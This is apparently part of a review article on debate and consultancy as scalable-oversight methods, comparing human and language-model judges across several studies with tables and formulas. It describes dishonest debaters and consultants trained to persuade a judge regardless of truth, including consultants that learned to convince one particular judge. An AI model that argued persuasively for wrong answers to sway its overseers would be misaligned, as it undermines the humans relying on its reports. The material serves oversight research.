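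The models differed greatly in how often the replies swayed them. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. The models still agreed more with one another than with the posters, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55.

To see which features were associated with success, the team fitted one statistical model to the posters' decisions and another to the pooled decisions of the eight language models. The table shows the odds ratios for most of the features. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with more persuasion, and one below 1 means less. An odds ratio of 1.46 would raise a 50% chance of success to 59%.

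| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lists or similar formatting in the reply | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
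| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

Length had the strongest positive association for both people and models, and the estimate was slightly higher for people. As in the debate tournament, longer replies probably also contained better reasons, so the estimates don't measure the effect of length alone. Still, they suggest that a preference for long arguments isn't unique to language models.

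The clearest contrast is in vocabulary. For a post with the set of distinct words $P$ and a reply with the set $R$, leaving out common words such as "the", the team calculated

$$\text{dissimilarity} = 1 - \frac{|P \cap R|}{|P \cup R|}$$

If a post has 40 such words, the reply has 30 and they share 10, the dissimilarity is $1 - 10/60$, or 0.83. People were more often persuaded by replies that scored high on this measure, while models favoured replies whose wording was closer to the post's. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a human preference for new ideas. But the measure only compares words, and a reply can make a new point in the poster's own terms. In a further analysis with 40 overlapping features, neither word count nor the corresponding measure of shared vocabulary was significant for people or models. That may be because several features measured almost the same thing, but it still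 makes the difference between people and models less certain.

The evidence for other differences is weaker. The odds ratios for formatting are practically equal for people and models, although Chen and colleagues report that models respond more to it. The result for models was statistically significant and the result for people narrowly missed significance, probably because the eight models made about 48,000 decisions and people made only about 6,000. Assertive wording made people more likely to favor a reply and had no detectable effect on models, but the team tested each group separately and did not test whether the two odds ratios differed.

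GPT-5.1 also labelled the replies for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded posters 42% of the time and models 24% of the time on average. Only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the figure for posters is based on about 25 successful replies. Replies that combined all three appeals were much more common, and they persuaded posters 57% of the time and models 66%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to credibility, but some of this nine-point difference may reflect how readily several of the models accepted replies of any kind.

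For at least one model, the instructions mattered more than any of these features. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but only about 20% when the team told it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers, and most of their sensitivities moved closer to those of people. Some of the measured difference between people and models therefore comes from asking the model to play a role, as it did with induced beliefs in debate.

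A delta records that someone changed their mind, whether or not the new view is true. Only 28% of the posts made a factual claim that evidence could in principle settle, and the rest were about what is good or what people should do. A model that disagrees with a poster hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and a judge in a debate on a factual question might do better by resisting some of the features that win deltas. The posters were also judging replies to their own opinions. Another reader might have disagreed with them almost as often as the models did, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone else to judge the replies.

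### Which advocates people and models find persuasive

Suttle and Lillis compared people with each other. Two law graduates each read 180 pairs of legal arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same party in the same case. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, for a kappa of 0.116, which is within the range Chen and colleagues found between models and posters. The tasks differ, but this shows that a low kappa between a model and a person needn't mean that the model differs from people in general.

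The next table shows how often each graduate preferred the arguments of each model.

| Author of the argument | Graduate 1 | Graduate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates and the model judges preferred GPT-5.1, but the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate did. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the models respond to something the graduates didn't consider important. Each percentage comes from 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the lower three models is uncertain, except for the first graduate's low opinion of Gemini 3 Pro. The graduates also rated arguments for the same side and never decided a case, whereas the model judges chose between opposing parties.

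For the model judges, the choice of advocate could decide the case. Suttle and Lillis measured this with

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of wins by two advocates over $n$ trials. Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so without any effect of the advocate both should win half the time and $p_2$ should be zero. For the most unequal pair of advocates, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. The stronger advocate therefore won between 63% and 91% of the time on the same set of cases.

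Good advocates may win because they find better legal points or because they write more persuasively. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other and gave only one copy a summary of the arguments that real lawyers had made in the case. They did this with two advocates before four judges. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only the 68% was individually significant. Content clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much style also contributes to winning.

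A low $p_2$ can mean that a judge sticks to its own view of the law, or that almost any argument persuades it and it can't tell which of two opposing ones is stronger. The second explanation seems to fit GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, which was among the judges least affected by who was arguing across all pairs of advocates. When it read only an argument against its initial verdict, it changed that verdict 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its larger thinking budget, did so 7% of the time.

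In actual debates, human judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Khan and colleagues inferred from this that people and models rank debaters differently. As consultants, both models were also much less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo, which fits a human ranking with GPT-4-Turbo first and the other two close together.

The experiment was too small to establish that ranking. Its 519 judgements covered two debaters and two protocols, or about 130 per combination if evenly divided. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about ten points, so a real gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo could have gone undetected. Model judges don't all produce the same ranking. The order of some of the 20 debaters in Khan and colleagues' main tournament changed with the judge, although no judge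 clearly favoured debaters built on its own model.

The debaters differed in ways that might matter to a reader. Claude 2.1 used more quotations than the others, but shorter ones, and GPT-4-Turbo used long, mostly accurate ones. People may care less than models about the differences between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, or may find a serious fault in each. Having people judge debates between the two, with the number and length of quotations held equal, would help to decide between these possibilities.

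### People who know what the system believes

In a debate, the judge doesn't know which answer the model would have given if asked directly. Outside experiments, an overseer often does know, and that knowledge can sway people regardless of the arguments. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had been told that a system was correct most of the time but not always.

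The first study had 192 participants, recruited through Prolific, and used difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. Before the conversation, half of them also read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong.

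Those two results can both be true because the model was usually right. If reading both sides raised accuracy by 12 points on the quarter of questions where the model is wrong, a loss of only four points on the other three quarters would cancel the gain. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would be right on 75% of the questions, so a method that encourages doubt has to do so mainly on the questions the model gets wrong. Experiments in which each side is right half the time can't reveal this loss, because deferring to a consultant there is no better than guessing.

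In the second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when they were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues describe the risk as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, combined with a habit of trusting machines. The system's record is more than a surface cue, because an answer from a source that is right 75% of the time is more likely to be true. But people can't tell from the record which answers are wrong, and those who looked for that information themselves often became more convinced of a wrong answer.

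These experiments had no model judges, so they can't show whether people are more or less prone to this than models. They do show that human verdicts don't reflect argument quality alone. There is reasonably good evidence that people and models are swayed by different things, especially in how they respond to the wording of replies, but people also favoured longer replies and leaned towards one position when guessing. Even after correction for length and order, a model judge might still not be swayed by the same arguments as a person.

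## How the choice of judge changes the measured benefit of debate

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate made both human judges and the model judge 28 percentage points more accurate than they were with no help. Consultancy added 18 points for people but only 6 for the model. Compared with consultancy, debate therefore seems to help the model about twice as much as people, adding 22 points rather than 10.

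### The share of the gap that debate closes

A 28-point gain is a larger share of the possible improvement for a judge who could have gained at most 30 points than for one who could have gained 45. The "gap recovered" measure accounts for this, and the last two columns show it for the main results of Khan and colleagues.

| Judge | No help | Full story | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
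|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 89% | 62% | 97% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |

By this measure, debate helped people considerably more than it helped the model. But the 89% accuracy for people who have the story, taken from Pang and colleagues, is only a lower bound. If the true figure is 100%, debate recovered 70% of the gap for people and consultancy 45%. With only 47 questions, the difference between 70% and the model's 63% could easily be chance.

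The doubtful accuracy figure for unaided people matters less here. If they would have scored 50% on these questions, the gain from debate would rise from 28 points to 38, but the share of the gap recovered would still be 97%.

On the 400 questions that only models judged, debate recovered 60% of the gap. The share that consultancy recovered fell as judges got stronger. Stronger judges understood the full story better, which widened the gap, but their accuracy in consultancy hardly rose.

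### Judges who agree with the consultant

Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability $t$ when it is right and $f$ when it is wrong. Weighting right and wrong consultants equally gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{t-f}{2}$$

A judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between $t$, the rate at which the judge accepts right consultants, and $f$, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong ones. A judge who always agrees therefore scores 50%, as does one who never agrees. People scored 78%, so they accepted right consultants 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The model judge scored 54%, so its difference was 8 points.

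A strong habit of agreeing also limits how large this difference can be. Let $A = (t+f)/2$ be the share of all consultants whom the judge accepts. Since $t$ can't exceed 1, $f$ must be at least $2A - 1$, and for any $A$ above one half

$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{3}{2} - A$$

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the GPT-4-Turbo judge that Khan and colleagues used agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Such a judge can't be more than 60% accurate, even if every consultant it rejects is wrong. Debate doesn't have this limit, because agreeing with one debater means rejecting the other. An easily convinced judge therefore loses accuracy in consultancy but may lose none in debate, and the difference appears as a benefit of debate.

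Some human judges also agree too readily. Rahman and colleagues report how many judges of COVID-19 claims ended up right, split by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge initially agreed with the consultant. These counts are enough to calculate $t$ and $f$ before and after the consultancy.

| Judges' views | Agreed with a right consultant | Agreed with a wrong consultant | Accuracy from the formula |
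|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 86% | 36% → 71% | 63.4% → 57.3% |
| Sceptical | 61% → 82% | 42% → 53% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 62% → 84% | 39% → 63% | 61.4% → 60.7% |

(The final accuracies of 60.0% overall and 55.9% for mainstream judges that Rahman and colleagues give are slightly lower because 230 of their 448 consultants happened to be wrong.)

Overall, consultants won over another 22% of the judges when they were right and another 23% when they were wrong, so accuracy didn't improve. Wrong consultants gained 35 points among mainstream judges and only 11 among sceptics, which accounts for most of the difference between the two groups.

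Human judges can also be too skeptical. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges would have accepted only about 44% of the GPT-4 consultant's answers if half of them had been correct.

### Consultants on both sides

If much of debate's lead over consultancy comes from the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant, a fairer form of consultancy should reduce it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tests two such forms, again using QuALITY stories that the judge can't see. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the program averages the judge's probabilities for each answer. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance after reading the case for A, and B a 70% chance after reading the case for B. The second judgment gives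 A a 30% chance, so A averages 60% and wins. Averaging cancels out the judge's tendency to agree with each consultant. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together. The only difference from debate is that neither consultant has seen what the other wrote.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Before this training, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have capped its accuracy at 78%. The trained judge was right in 68% of single consultancies, 72% of ensembled consultancies, 75% of double consultancies, where it heard both sides, and 77% of debates. Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, and hearing both sides accounts for seven of them.

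One-round debates, in which the debaters cannot reply to each other, gave verdicts as accurate as those from debates with more rounds, so rebuttals do not seem to explain the remaining two points. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than GPT-4, and may have been poor at refuting each other.

The debaters' training may also explain part of the difference. At each turn, the researchers had the model write two alternative speeches, played the debate to its end from each, and took the judge's final confidence in the model's side as the reward $r$. They converted the two rewards into a target probability that the first speech was better:

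$$P(\text{first is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

With $\gamma = 7$, the value used for debate, rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of 80%. Training then moved the model's preference between the speeches closer to the target. The reward does not depend on which answer is correct.

Debaters trained this way won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, up from 31% before this stage, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained by the same method convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants quoted about 70% less, although that trend was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from the first.

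An untrained GPT-4o judge rated the successive versions of the debaters in nearly the same order as the judge they had trained against (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned what convinces one judge, which may not convince others. Nobody has shown these speeches to people, so it is unknown whether the debaters' improvement would carry over to human judges.

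### Consultants who choose their own answer

Another way to strengthen consultancy is to let the consultant defend the answer it believes. If it is right in a share $c$ of cases, then

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,t + (1-c)(1-f)$$

and a judge who always agrees scores $c$ instead of 50%. The people who judged COVID-19 claims had $t$ at 84% and $f$ at 63%. With the same rates and a consultant who is right 88% of the time, their accuracy would be 78% instead of 61%. A debate that left judges 70% accurate would beat the first kind of consultancy by nine points and lose to the second by eight, although the judges' responses to a consultant are identical in both.

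Kenton and colleagues compared this open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it believes and its opponent must defend the other. They used existing sessions in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had been assigned the answer it would have chosen anyway. On questions about a hidden article, where Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

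When the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in open debate, where it faced an opponent, than when it argued unopposed. But they also rejected more right answers, and because right answers were more common, this loss cancelled or outweighed the gain. Recchia and colleagues found a similar trade-off with people who read arguments for both answers.

Kenton and colleagues argue that noticing the stronger model's mistakes matters most when the judge's verdicts will be used to train that model. If the judge agrees with everything, training rewards the model's errors. Someone who only wants answers from a model that is right 88% of the time might still prefer the consultant.

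### Judges with few mistakes left to correct

Judges who already know most of the answers can't gain many points. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate added 16 points to people's accuracy and less than 6 to GPT-5.2's, but GPT-5.2 could have gained 15 at most. The share of errors that debate removes allows for this:

$$\text{errors removed} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{100\% - \text{accuracy before}}$$

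Debate removed about 28% of the people's errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's, so the order of the two reverses.

However, GPT-5.2 is a favourable example. Among the other models without an induced belief, only Gemini 3 Flash made fewer errors after the debate. Its errors fell by 43%, but it made so few that the drop could be chance. In the larger pool of 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, errors fell by 20%.

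Errors removed is also a harsh measure for an accurate judge. In terms of the starting accuracy $a$ and the rates at which a judge corrects wrong answers ($r$) and abandons right ones ($q$),

$$\text{errors removed} = r - q\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

At 85% accuracy, there are 5.7 times as many right answers as wrong ones ($a/(1-a) = 5.7$), so abandoning 1% of the right answers cancels out correcting 5.7% of the wrong ones. If GPT-5.2 corrected half of its wrong answers, it could have abandoned only about 2% of the right ones.

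The table shows how much the benefit of debate depends on the judge and the comparison. A negative figure in the last column means that judges made more errors with debate.

| Study | Judge | Debate compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy after debate | Benefit in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% | 28 | 70% |
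| Khan and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 78% | 88% | 10 | 45% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No help | 48% | 76% | 28 | 54% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy | 54% | 76% | 22 | 48% |
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | People | Consultancy | 74% | 84% | 10 | 38% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | People | Consultancy | 80% | 78% | −2 | −10% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Their earlier answer | 63.2% | 70.1% | 7 | 19% |
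| Rahman and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% | 10 | 25% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Their earlier answer | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16 | 28% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 48.8% | 57.6% | 9 | 17% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Its earlier answer | 84.8% | 90.4% | 6 | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Its earlier answer | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6 | −43% |
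| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 76.6% | 78.9% | 2 | 10% |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | Single consultancy | 68% | 77% | 9 | 28% |
| The same | The same | Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 77% | 5 | 18% |
| The same | The same | Double consultancy | 75% | 77% | 2 | 8% |

Human judges scored 9 or 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy in four of the five comparisons. The agreement is partly luck, since most of these estimates could be off by several points. Language model judges scored 2 to 22 points higher with debate. Much of that range comes from differences in how readily the model judge agreed with a lone consultant and how strong a form of consultancy the researchers used.

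In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised accuracy over consultancy by 10 points for people and 22 points for GPT-4-Turbo, but the last column shows that it removed just under half of the errors for both. The model gained more points because it made twice as many errors as people did under consultancy.

### How strong the judge is and what it has to judge

Kenton and colleagues varied both the judge and the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and the questions covered exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The last set combined text with images. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

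Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, although the result for images is unclear. The main text calls consultancy significantly worse there, while the appendix makes an exception of that task. Kenton and colleagues themselves consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time, and they put more weight on the comparison with no help:

| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against no help, nothing hidden |
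|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest, though none did as well as when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped only GPT-3.5, and that result (p = 0.037) is weak evidence because the study makes so many comparisons. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the questions with images, and debate made no significant difference on those questions.

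Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could not benefit from a debate between copies of itself. The two judges of intermediate strength are the best test of oversight, and they gained little or nothing.

Carro and colleagues see the same pattern in their own results. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters, and the small open-weight models may have been too weak to follow them. But people did benefit from debate, even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest of all, so the size of the gap can't be all that matters. A person who has never heard of mirror-image molecules may still be much better than a small model at telling which side has answered the other's point.

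Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong verdicts as a judge often came from errors in its own reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that it judged incorrectly. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, it made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In six of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer.

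Those failures differ from the ones Khan and colleagues found among human judges, who most often erred in debate because the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages. Better debaters would have helped those judges, but might not have helped one who ignored a correct objection. The tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between people and models.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that models judge debates poorly because developers train and select them to answer questions directly. Two simple remedies did not help. Showing the judge up to six solved examples made no significant difference, although examples had helped GPT-4-Turbo on QuALITY. Asking the judge to reason before answering made no difference or lowered its accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

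### Judges who check what a critic claims

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. In their version of debate, a model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues accordingly. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

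They score the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because the proposer is usually right on some tasks and a judge could do well by approving everything. For each class of solution, correct or incorrect,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly puts there and $FN$ the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average for the two classes. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is 70% accurate, but its scores for the two classes are 82% and zero, so its macro-F1 is 41%. Gains on this scale aren't comparable with the accuracy gains in the other studies.

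| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate in macro-F1 | Judge checked the claims, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
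| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was without seeing any arguments. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairings gained, because it was about nine points both for the larger Qwen pair, which gained, and for the gpt-oss pair, which didn't.

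The judges also used the critic differently. For the last column, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, the judge nearly always did. The gpt-oss judge checked most solutions when there was only a proposer, but when a critic was added, it usually just summarised what the proposer and critic had said.

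Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is still a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. The better critics and the more careful judges always occurred together, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better in consultancy.

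Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges approved incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 points without making them reject many more correct ones. The judge's leanings affected which verdicts changed. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions when given no arguments, so its verdicts shifted most towards accepting them.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who read only the openings gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Likewise, one-round debates about QuALITY stories were as useful as two-round ones. Adding a second consultant nearly closed the gap to debate on QuALITY, but didn't close it on the programming tasks. The second consultant on QuALITY had to argue for the opposite answer, so the judge always heard a case against the first. On the programming tasks, a second consultant could defend its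 own solution without mentioning the flaws in the other one.

### Which of these patterns researchers have tested with people

Of debate's measured benefits, its advantage over a single assigned consultant has the most evidence from human judges. Researchers have partly tested whether better debaters help human judges. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were less accurate with weaker debaters, but the weaker debaters were different models from the stronger ones. Researchers have measured the gains from training one model to debate only with model judges.

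Nobody has tested ensembled or double consultancy with people, which would show how much of their ten-point gain from debate comes simply from hearing both sides. The closest evidence is that pooled verdicts from people who had heard consultants on either side were more accurate. An experimenter could show people two consultants' opening speeches side by side and compare their accuracy with that of people who read a full debate. If people respond as the model judges did, most of the benefit would remain, but people may use rebuttals more than the models did.

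There is only weak evidence on how a human judge's strength affects the benefit of debate. Carro and colleagues split people by how confident they were before the debate, assuming that less confident people know less. The less confident group gained about four points more, but the difference wasn't significant at any cutoff they tried. Confidence is also a poor measure of the ability to follow an argument, which seems to be what Gemma 7B lacked.

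Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues tested models on tasks without hidden text, but no person has judged those tasks. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. People might check a critic's claims more carefully than the gpt-oss judge did, or they might skip the checking because it takes them far longer. A direct test would have programmers judge the same solutions with and without the critic's opening statement. Researchers would also have to measure how well each programmer spots incorrect solutions alone, since a critic that is no better at this may not help.

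## Whether a model judge can stand in for a human one

Researchers could skip tests with human judges if a model judge gave the same result, but what counts as the same result depends on what they want to know. The easiest standard to meet is ranking, which requires the model to put protocols in the same order as people do, for example with debate above consultancy. Accuracy is stricter and requires the model to be right about as often as people under each protocol. Agreement is the strictest and requires the model to give the same verdict as a person on the same case.

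A judge that fully meets the agreement standard also meets the other two, but partial agreement guarantees much less. When a question has two answers, the accuracies of two judges can differ only because of the cases on which their verdicts differ, so

$$|p_h - p_m| \le 1 - a$$

where $p_h$ and $p_m$ are the accuracies of the human and the model, and $a$ is the share of cases on which they agree. Judges who agree on 68% of cases could still be 32 points apart in accuracy.

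Ranking is enough for screening protocols. A team with ten versions of debate and the budget to test two of them with people can let a model pick the two. Estimating how often human overseers would be right requires accuracy. Replacing human labels in training requires agreement, because the system learns from each verdict and not from their average. (If the labels record facts, a model that is more accurate than people could be a better source of labels than they are. But its verdicts would then say little about human judges.)

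### The case for model judges

Debate beat consultancy for human judges and for every model judge in both Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiments and Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiments. The model judges included six models from four developers. Khan and colleagues take their results as a sign that debate is robust to differences in judges' skill.

Models also allow comparisons that would be very slow with people. Suppose accuracy is around 75% and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two protocols. That takes nearly 1,200 verdicts per protocol. At nine minutes a verdict, human judges would need about 350 hours for both protocols, and about 1,750 hours for ten. Carro and colleagues analysed more than six times as many model decisions as those ten protocols would need.

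A model judge might be useful even if it is less accurate than people. In the hidden-story experiment, people were more accurate than the models in every format. If that were true in general, a protocol that gets a model to 76% accuracy should get people to at least 76%, so a developer could rely on the model's figure without overestimating human accuracy.

### Judges that start or finish ahead of people

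This argument requires the model to be the weaker judge, and in two later studies it often wasn't. GPT-4o judged COVID-19 claims as accurately as people did, and seven or eight points more accurately with a persona. In the debates about little-known technologies, all five proprietary models without an induced belief were at least 21 points more accurate than people, so their accuracy was not a lower bound for human accuracy.

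Those five models were already far ahead of people before the debate. A model judge's accuracy is therefore most plausible as a conservative estimate of human accuracy when the judge can't know the answer in advance, as with a hidden story that the model hasn't memorised. The no-help baseline is a partial check on this. If a model scores well above people when neither has help, its accuracy after debate is not a lower bound for theirs.

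Choosing a weaker model doesn't solve the problem. Gemma-3-4B finished ten points below people in the technology debates, so its accuracy was a low estimate of theirs. But its accuracy had fallen 25 points during the debate, while people's had risen. A team that used Gemma to screen protocols would have rejected one that helps people.

A model judge can also produce a low estimate of accuracy but a high estimate of debate's lead over consultancy, as GPT-4-Turbo did when the stories were hidden.

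Having a model judge more cases doesn't remove this kind of error. A hundred independent human verdicts give an estimate of human accuracy with a standard error of at most five percentage points. If a model's accuracy differs from people's by more than that, those hundred verdicts are a better guide to human accuracy than any number of model verdicts. In the hidden-story debates, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy differed from people's by 12 points.

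The ranking standard is easier to meet, but models don't always meet it. With hidden stories, people did equally well in static and interactive debate, but models did worse in interactive debate, so screening with models would have counted against the interactive version. The evidence that models rank protocols as people do comes mainly from comparing debate with consultancy, and ranking two protocols at random would give the right order half the time. None of these studies had people and models rank a long list of protocols, which is what screening involves.

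### Agreement on the same claims

Rahman and colleagues ran model judges on every claim that a person had judged, under the same protocol, and counted how often the two verdicts matched.

| Protocol | Model judge | Agreement with all people | With mainstream judges | With sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Ordinary instructions | 67.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Debate | Persona | 66.1% | 67.2% | 64.8% |
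| Consultancy | Ordinary instructions | 52.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Consultancy | Persona | 64.7% | 67.4% | 62.0% |

They tested these figures against 50%, the agreement expected from tossing a coin. But two judges who are usually right agree more often than that even if they have nothing else in common, because they agree whenever both are right. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

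$$a_0 = p_h\,p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors would agree on 58% of claims (both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%). In debate, people and the model agreed on 67.9%, about ten points more. Two equally accurate judges could agree on every claim, so the observed agreement was about a quarter of the way from 58% to 100%.

Even those ten points don't necessarily mean the model judges as people do. Some claims are hard for almost everyone, so different judges tend to get the same ones wrong. A better benchmark is how often two people agree on the same claim. The 448 debates covered at most 121 claims, so many claims must have had several human verdicts, and the same data could provide that figure.

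Personas raised the model judges' accuracy in debate to at least 77% but slightly lowered their agreement with people, to 66.1%. A judge with that accuracy whose errors were independent of people's would agree with them on about 61% of claims, so agreement beyond that level fell from ten percentage points to five. If anything, the personas made the judges less like the people they were imitating. For sceptics, whose views probably differ most from the model's ordinary answers, agreement fell by almost six points, though with only 216 debates, that drop could be due to chance.

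In consultancy, giving model judges personas raised their agreement with human judges by 12.5 percentage points, to 64.7%. People were right in 60% of consultancies, so a judge who was always right would have agreed with them only 60% of the time. The persona judges' higher rate suggests that they made some of the same mistakes as people.

One possible reason is that people and the model both trusted the consultant too much. People accepted the consultant's answer in 73% of sessions. Suppose a model hears a consultant defend the same answer that the person heard defended, and accepts a fixed share of answers regardless of the claim. If it accepts 55% of them, it agrees with people 52% of the time, and if it accepts 82%, it agrees with them 65% of the time. These are almost exactly the observed figures, so greater trust in consultants could explain the whole increase in agreement, even if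 the personas did nothing to reproduce how particular people judge particular claims.

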